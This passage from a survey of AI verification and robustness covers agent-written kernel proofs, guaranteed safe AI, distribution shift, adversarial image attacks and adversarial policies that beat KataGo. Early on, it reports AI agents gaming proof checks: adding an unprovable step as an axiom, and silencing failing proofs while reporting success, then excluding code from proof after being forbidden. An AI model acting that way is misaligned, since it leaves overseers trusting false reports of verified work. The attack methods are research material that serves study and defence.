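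If both researchers had worked every one of those days, the total would be a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the part of the proof specific to seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once, sudden power failures and the compiled program itself, none of which the 2009 seL4 proof included. But Klein and colleagues proved that every request to seL4 finishes. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may output but does not require any output, so a kernel that froze would still satisfy it.

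Updating proofs after code changes also became faster. Adding a simple feature to seL4 took a day of programming and up to a week of new proof work, and one awkward change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year. For 25 updates to xv6, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof, and about 12 hours in the slowest case.

The work found ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in a program that runs on it. In one case, an agent could not complete a proof about deleted folders because the kernel had a bug that could crash it.

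The agents still needed expert help. They were good at completing proofs of clearly specified functions but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about programs that run at the same time, so the researchers supplied much of the design, in about 6,000 prompts. The agents also looked for ways around difficulties. When a bug made one statement unprovable, an agent added the missing step as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. An automatic report of all the axioms exposed the addition.

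Another problem was harder to notice. At one stage, the theorem about crash recovery assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the theorem worthless. The checker accepted the proof because it was valid. A design document mentioned the flaw, but the researchers had not read it in full and learned of the flaw only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects.

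*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports similar behaviour from agents that wrote and verified security software, including code for encryption and secure network connections. One agent silenced the proof steps it could not complete and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead.

Philipp estimates from one module that the agents reduced the human supervision needed by a factor of 20 to 40. That module took about six hours to supervise, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. For most modules, the proofs show only that the program will not hit errors such as reading outside its memory. In one module, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the formula, and the mistake became apparent only when the program failed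 to communicate with standard software.

AI agents can help close some of these gaps. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check the output of automatic solvers, so a solver bug can no longer make a false proof pass. This addresses the kind of tool failure that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet. The approach still depends on people protecting the specification, because agents can also produce convincing evidence for incorrect software.

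Researchers have applied these proofs to working software, though not yet to software that many people depend on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put at least one of their repairs into the official version of xv6, an operating system used for teaching. Philipp's messaging program exchanges messages over a real network, but Philipp describes several of the network programs as prototypes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

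A kernel or an encryption program has a fairly clear job, but the job of an AI system that acts in the world is much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to such systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

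For an AI that decides which women to recall after a mammogram, the specification might limit the chance that a cancer goes undiagnosed for a year. The world model would have to describe how tumours grow, how many women return for a second appointment and how doctors respond to the AI's advice. If fewer women return than the model allows for, the guarantee no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

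The main objection is that nobody can specify "do no harm" or model the physical world well enough. The proposal accepts much of this. It calls harm a vague concept with disputed borderline cases, and notes that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the world. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. The proposal also calls it doubtful that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a general AI.

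Proponents reply that a specification can use a narrower substitute for harm, as engineers already do when they prove that a robot will avoid collisions. They also reply that a world model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check that the AI is safe in every case. This is sound, but a long enough list may leave the AI with almost no permitted actions.

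The model can also include a bound on its own error. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this minimum is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and if the evidence comes from observation, the limits on testing for very rare failures apply again.

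Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. However, an AI could have such a model in a form that no person can check. Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Making them explicit is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough.

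Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, makes a related argument about high-reliability engineering. Engineers who build a space probe's sensor have an exact specification for it. The sensor must report a certain quantity at fixed intervals, with limited noise, under stated conditions. The engineers understand the device well enough to predict its behaviour, and they test those predictions. Byrnes argues that no such specification is possible for the actions of an AI that could found and run an innovative company. In 1994 Jeff Bezos could not have followed a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented that business yet. Much of the value of such an AI would come from doing things its designers had not thought of.

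One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to apply these engineering methods to that rule either. AI companies already write long documents on how their chatbots should behave, but these are in ordinary language and another AI system would have to interpret them. Dalrymple and colleagues place that approach at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want).

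Another answer is that engineers can still make the parts reliable, for instance by ensuring a model resists a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a dry indoor track before driving it fast in cold rain. The disagreement is largely about how far the AI's real work will differ from anything its developers can test. If developers can confine the AI to well-understood tasks, verified parts are very valuable, and a verified kernel could help confine it.

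Byrnes considers high-reliability engineering a minimum requirement for AI developers. A space probe has to work the first time it reaches its destination, and an AI with the power to take irreversible actions would likewise have to behave well the first time it could take one. Byrnes also suggests that the specification might have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but nobody yet knows how to write such a specification.

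## Experiments on data unlike the training data

Researchers can measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar data by training it on one collection and testing it on another. The results depend partly on how the two collections differ.

Sometimes the inputs look different from the training data, but the correct answers stay the same. For example, ecologists photograph wildlife with automatic cameras, and the angle, lighting and background of a zebra photo change with each new camera.

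In other cases, some correct answers become more common and others less common. Suppose a mammogram classifier flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. In a screening programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, only about 8% of the women it flags have the disease. In a specialist clinic where 30% have cancer, about 89% of the women it flags do. A developer who knows the new frequency can correct for this change without retraining the model.

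The correct answer for the same input can also change. For example, an email asking people to confirm a delivery address was probably genuine until scammers copied the format. A spam filter cannot learn about this change from older emails, however many it has.

### Cues that work only in the training data

Training rewards any feature that predicts the answer, even if it is unrelated to the task. Suppose a network learns to find tumours in tissue slides from two hospitals. One stains its slides dark and supplies 90% of the tumour slides, while the other uses a paler stain and supplies 90% of the healthy ones. The network could then classify 90% of the slides correctly from darkness alone.

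A network can measure darkness with very few parameters, but recognising the shape of a cancerous cell takes coordinated changes across many layers, so using darkness reduces the error fastest early in training. Once the network is right on most slides, the remaining error is smaller and does less to train it to recognise shapes. At a third hospital that stains everything dark, a network that relies on darkness will report tumours everywhere. Testing it on more slides from the first two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the cue still works there.

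### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs, so the high scores might have depended on those particular images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original process. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected the ones that showed a given object. The researchers then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones.

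Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For each point that models gained on the old test, they therefore gained slightly more than a point on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

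The more likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs could therefore change accuracy by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in how the new test's images were matched to the original's. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some unclear photographs got high selection rates by luck, more often among the new candidates. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The new test is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than it first seemed, though people score about as well on both sets.

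### The WILDS benchmark

ImageNet is a research collection, and the differences between its two test sets are subtle. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Five of them report accuracy in a form that is easy to compare:

| Task | What changes | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
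| Detecting toxic comments | From all comments to the worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | From the average to reviewers at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A model's accuracy may fall on new data partly because the data are harder, not only because they are unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, so the heads are harder to pick out even for a model trained there. To separate these effects, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on images from the new region and tested both models on the same fields. The second scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so unfamiliarity with the region accounted for a loss of about 14 points. The second model's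 low score suggests that the fields were also hard in themselves.

Three training methods designed to cope with shifts mostly failed to help. One, which trains a network to favour features that look alike at every hospital, reduced accuracy at detecting tumours from 70.3% to 59.5%. Another, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, raised the score on toxic comments from 56% to 70%, still far below 92%.

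WILDS cannot show how often distribution shifts seriously reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the drop was large. They left out several where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects on the road in new places.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. On several pairs of datasets, nearly all the models fell on one line, whatever their size, architecture or training time. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on the satellite images. The theoretical bound on error under shift would allow much more scatter.

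Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty, and suppose that the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the bell-curve function used in randomised smoothing. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides makes the converted accuracy a linear function of skill. This is true of any such test set, so plotting models' converted accuracies on one set against those on another also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's converted accuracy falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.3 takes an 80% model to 71% and a 90% model to 84%, so the better model loses fewer percentage points.

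The explanation assumes that the same images are hard for all models, and the linear relation can fail when they aren't. Miller and colleagues found tumour classifiers that all scored 95% at familiar hospitals but between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at a new one. The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data and many irrelevant features can together make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

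### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data may show only that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

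Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on ordinary and shifted data, and β is the line fitted to standard models.

Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 68.6% for the first on shifted data, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. The line predicts 79.7% for the second, so its effective robustness is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points. The second model is still more accurate on both kinds of data, so someone choosing between them would usually want it. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method has made a model less sensitive to shift.

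By this measure, most methods had achieved little by 2020. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used techniques intended to make them robust. Resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise, seldom carried over to natural shifts. Training on more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Models trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.2.

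### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was the first model to rise far above the line. It learned by matching 400 million pictures from the internet to their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

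Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet could not have learned cues that work only on ImageNet. They then used ImageNet's labels to fit a classifier to CLIP's internal features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly, and almost all the extra robustness disappeared.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on data unlike it, so learning from language did not explain CLIP's robustness.

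Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on about 15 million Flickr photographs, a more varied set. One model learned from the images alone and used the captions only to look up category names. It was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with their full captions. They concluded that the variety of the pictures explained most of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use millions of varied pictures without labelling each one by hand.

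However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was no more robust to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur than standard ImageNet models. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues called the hope that a large enough dataset would make everything familiar "a naive assumption".

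### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The tumour classifiers that agreed at familiar hospitals and diverged at a new one are an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting parameters. The networks in each group scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied much more under stress tests. For instance, classifiers of retinal photographs diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

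Each network arrived at one of the possible solutions by chance. A developer who picks the model with the highest score on ordinary test data may therefore be choosing its behaviour on unfamiliar data almost at random. Stress tests can show how the models differ, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar data that someone thought to test.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also stay skilful on unfamiliar data while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

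In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured the goal the designers intended. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but designers can only apply this remedy if they first notice the coincidence. This kind of failure can do more damage than a loss of skill, because the system remains skilled at pursuing the wrong goal.

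A similar failure appears in current robot software. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the models in a simulator, showing one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The standard model completed none of its assigned tasks. It often carried out a task from the other group instead, which suggests that it was using the camera angle to select the task.

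Kim and colleagues also report results for models trained in the usual way. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest, succeeded on 95.3% of tasks under ordinary conditions and 93.6% with a new background. Its success rate fell to 76.8% under new lighting, 49.9% with noisy images and 10.4% when the camera's position changed. Their own method trains a robot to predict how a task will progress regardless of how the scene looks. It succeeded on between 68% and 70% of tasks under all four changes, but on only 81.6% under ordinary conditions. Its training included changes in viewpoint, appearance and image quality, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle kinds of change that were absent from its training.

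### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also sensitive to some changes that people barely notice. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 133 image changes of various kinds and strengths. On a general test of perception, most mild changes lowered a model's score by no more than one point. A mild "glass blur", which resembles a view through textured glass, lowered scores by about 8 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. The worst changes lowered scores by up to 34 points. How bad an image looks to a person therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model's score will fall. The models were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better.

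Artificial changes to images can still help testers choose which images to check. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 classifiers on digitally corrupted images and on images re-photographed from a screen or a print. For each model, they picked the 20% of images on which it was least confident in the right answer after digital corruption. These images accounted for 67% of the failures in mild screen photographs and 45% of those in prints. When they picked images by the model's confidence on the originals instead, the figures were 58% and 36%.

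An image can also be clear but contain something distracting. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to 506 images without changing the right answers. They compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. Blur and noise affected both kinds about equally, but the distractions harmed the reasoning versions more. One ordinary model lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The reasoning models often treated the irrelevant details as evidence. The score of GPT-5, a commercial model from 2025, fell from 81.6% to 78.1%.

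In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used AI to generate difficult pictures. A language model adds details to a caption, an image generator draws the new scene, and an object detector checks that the original object is still there. The system keeps the picture that most confuses a weak classifier, then adds more details. After three rounds, the picture might show a dragonfly perched on a teacup and surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy fell by about 45% on classification and 23% on questions about images. These figures are closer to worst-case performance than to a failure rate in normal use, because the system selects difficult pictures.

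### When rankings change

A single score can also be a poor guide to which model will do best in a particular job. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on whether certain objects were present in photographs. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The models' rankings on the two kinds of question were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15).

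Mohammad and Younis explain the difference with a simple formula:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of misleading questions

Reliance is the extra error a model makes when the surroundings suggest the wrong answer. Researchers measured it by erasing objects from 100 photographs and leaving the rest of the scene. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 50 percentage points, while model B has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 10 percentage points. If the surroundings are misleading in 2% of questions, A's overall error is 6% and B's is 10.2%. If they are misleading in 80%, A's is 45% and B's is 18%.

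Using the formula to choose a model reduced error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two new image collections where most questions were misleading, but did not help on a third. The method needs several hundred labelled images from the new setting and works only for cues that somebody has identified.

General-purpose models show a similar pattern on office and research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The tasks came from one organisation and were more open-ended than most benchmark questions, so unfamiliarity may not be the only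 cause of the gap.

### New tests and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on small interactive games designed to be unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result ARC Prize verified.

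This is a large improvement in eight months, and it shows that such models can learn unfamiliar games. However, the perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Developers can also train on similar games once a test is public, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a completely different kind of task.

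### Whether test data can still be unfamiliar

Many of these experiments assume that researchers can tell which data are unlike the training data. This was fairly easy for models trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, but it is much harder for models trained on a large part of the internet. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models. A high score on a supposedly unfamiliar test might therefore mean only that the model had been trained on something similar.

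Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched a public collection of about 400 million captioned images for near-copies of the drawings in a test called ImageNet-Sketch. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training data. A CLIP model trained on the collection recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had near-copies in it, but only 35% of those without a similar picture.

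The researchers then removed every training image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet image did, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so near-copies help but do not explain most of CLIP's success. However, the researchers measured similarity with another CLIP model, so they may have missed similarities that such models do not detect.

Broad training also makes effective robustness harder to interpret. The formula treats ImageNet as ordinary data, which is reasonable for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 2.67% of ImageNet's test images among ImageNet's own training images, against 0.14% in the large collection. Part of CLIP's distance above the line may therefore come from comparing it with models that had an advantage on ImageNet.

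Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing one feature of an image and measuring the drop in performance, as Saxena and colleagues did. They don't need to know what was in the training data to do this, but the result doesn't show why the model failed. They can also use material newer than the model's training data, or private material such as Epoch's own work. A clinic with a new scanner can test the model on labelled images from that scanner without knowing whether similar images were in the training data.

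## Experiments with inputs built to cause errors

An attacker looks for the change to an image that does the most damage to a model's accuracy, and a very small change is often enough. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such attacks on image classifiers in 2013. A new camera or hospital also changes the images a model receives, but those changes aren't chosen to cause errors.

### Why a tiny change can flip an answer

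Consider a classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "malignant" and a negative total means "benign". The weights average 0.1 in size, and some are positive and others negative. An attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than three of the 255 grey levels. If the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, every change pushes the total down:

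10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

A total of 5 would fall to −5. With the usual formula for converting totals to probabilities, the classifier's estimated probability that the mass is malignant would drop from 99.3% to 0.7%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the total by only about 0.1, so a tester who adds random noise learns very little about what an attacker could do.

A neural network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one over small distances. The gradient plays the part of the weights, because it gives the rate at which the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack takes a single step:

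altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient)

Here ε is the largest change the threat model allows for each pixel, and the sign is +1 or −1. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, since the best direction changes along the way. If a pixel moves too far from its original value, the attack resets it to the nearest permitted value.

### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

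Adversarial training exposes a system to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues described its aim as minimising the worst-case error defined earlier. For each batch of training images, an attack searches for the most damaging permitted changes, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, each training step requires about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

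However, the attack used in training may not find the worst change. If that attack is weak, the network can reduce its training error by learning to resist only that attack. Many early defences had this weakness. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, describes how adversarial training countered single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, and a further defence against those also failed.

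Other defences blocked the attacker's method without removing the errors. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before passing the image to the network. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack cannot use it to choose which changes to make. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient without that step, then look for changes large enough to survive it. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A defence tested only against older attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

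Researchers now commonly test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare defences. AutoAttack may miss some image changes that cause errors, so its scores are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. A mathematical certificate gives a lower limit.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

For ImageNet, RobustBench lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 4 of the 255 grey levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust ImageNet model in RobustBench's July 2026 listing classified 78.8% of unaltered images correctly and 62.1% under attack. A standard network typically scores close to zero under the same attack. The listed models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

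That clearly improves on a leading defence described in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* in early 2023, which scored 74% on unaltered images and 43% under attack. But 62% is still very low for a system that has to withstand a determined attacker.

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones. The table gives averages for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. The last column covers only models for which Bunzel found a published score for a conventionally trained network of exactly the same architecture.

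| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size of 0.5, measured as in randomised smoothing | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |

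The accuracy losses are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources that used different training recipes. The gap is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary ImageNet model, which reached 91.0%, although some of that difference comes from its architecture. The loss has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

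A simple case shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose the outline of a mass gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The image also contains 10,000 faint, independent clues, each of which averages 0.03 in malignant cases and −0.03 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1. One clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every clue by 0.06 can reverse the sign of that average and make it wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that must withstand this attack has to ignore the faint clues and rely on the outline, which is right only 95% of the time.

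Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in a simplified setting, a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack can be unavoidable. For a clinic, losing 8.5 percentage points of accuracy would mean 85 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary images, in exchange for protection against attacks that may never happen.

### How a superhuman Go program lost

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. An attacker can only place stones or pass, so experiments don't need an artificial limit such as four grey levels.

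Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with a search, and it learned by playing itself. Researchers measure its search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

The attacker was a much smaller network that trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

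The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another attacker.

The new attacker exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it first, as an amateur would easily see, but it wrongly evaluates the ring as safe.

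This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, the attacker won 72%. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun using the first in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker, but when researchers trained that attacker further against them, it found slightly different rings that worked. Wu added examples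 from the new attacks to the training, but another attacker then beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

A different attacker found a mistake unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the recapture was illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the study, Wu suggests that the network did not learn to handle this case because the shape is usually harmless and the rule rarely matters. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same.

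The second defence was to train KataGo against an attacker over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the researchers then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against. It still lost regularly to the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, and to new attackers trained separately. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo.

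The third defence used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so KataGo might have trouble recognising a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits and, after further training, in 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

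The table shows the main results. An attacker's training compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| | | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
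| | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| | New attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The transformer's figure of 467% is high mostly because the transformer had so little training, not because the defence worked well. The original attacker had already used about four times as much compute as the transformer. Training it further to beat the transformer took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

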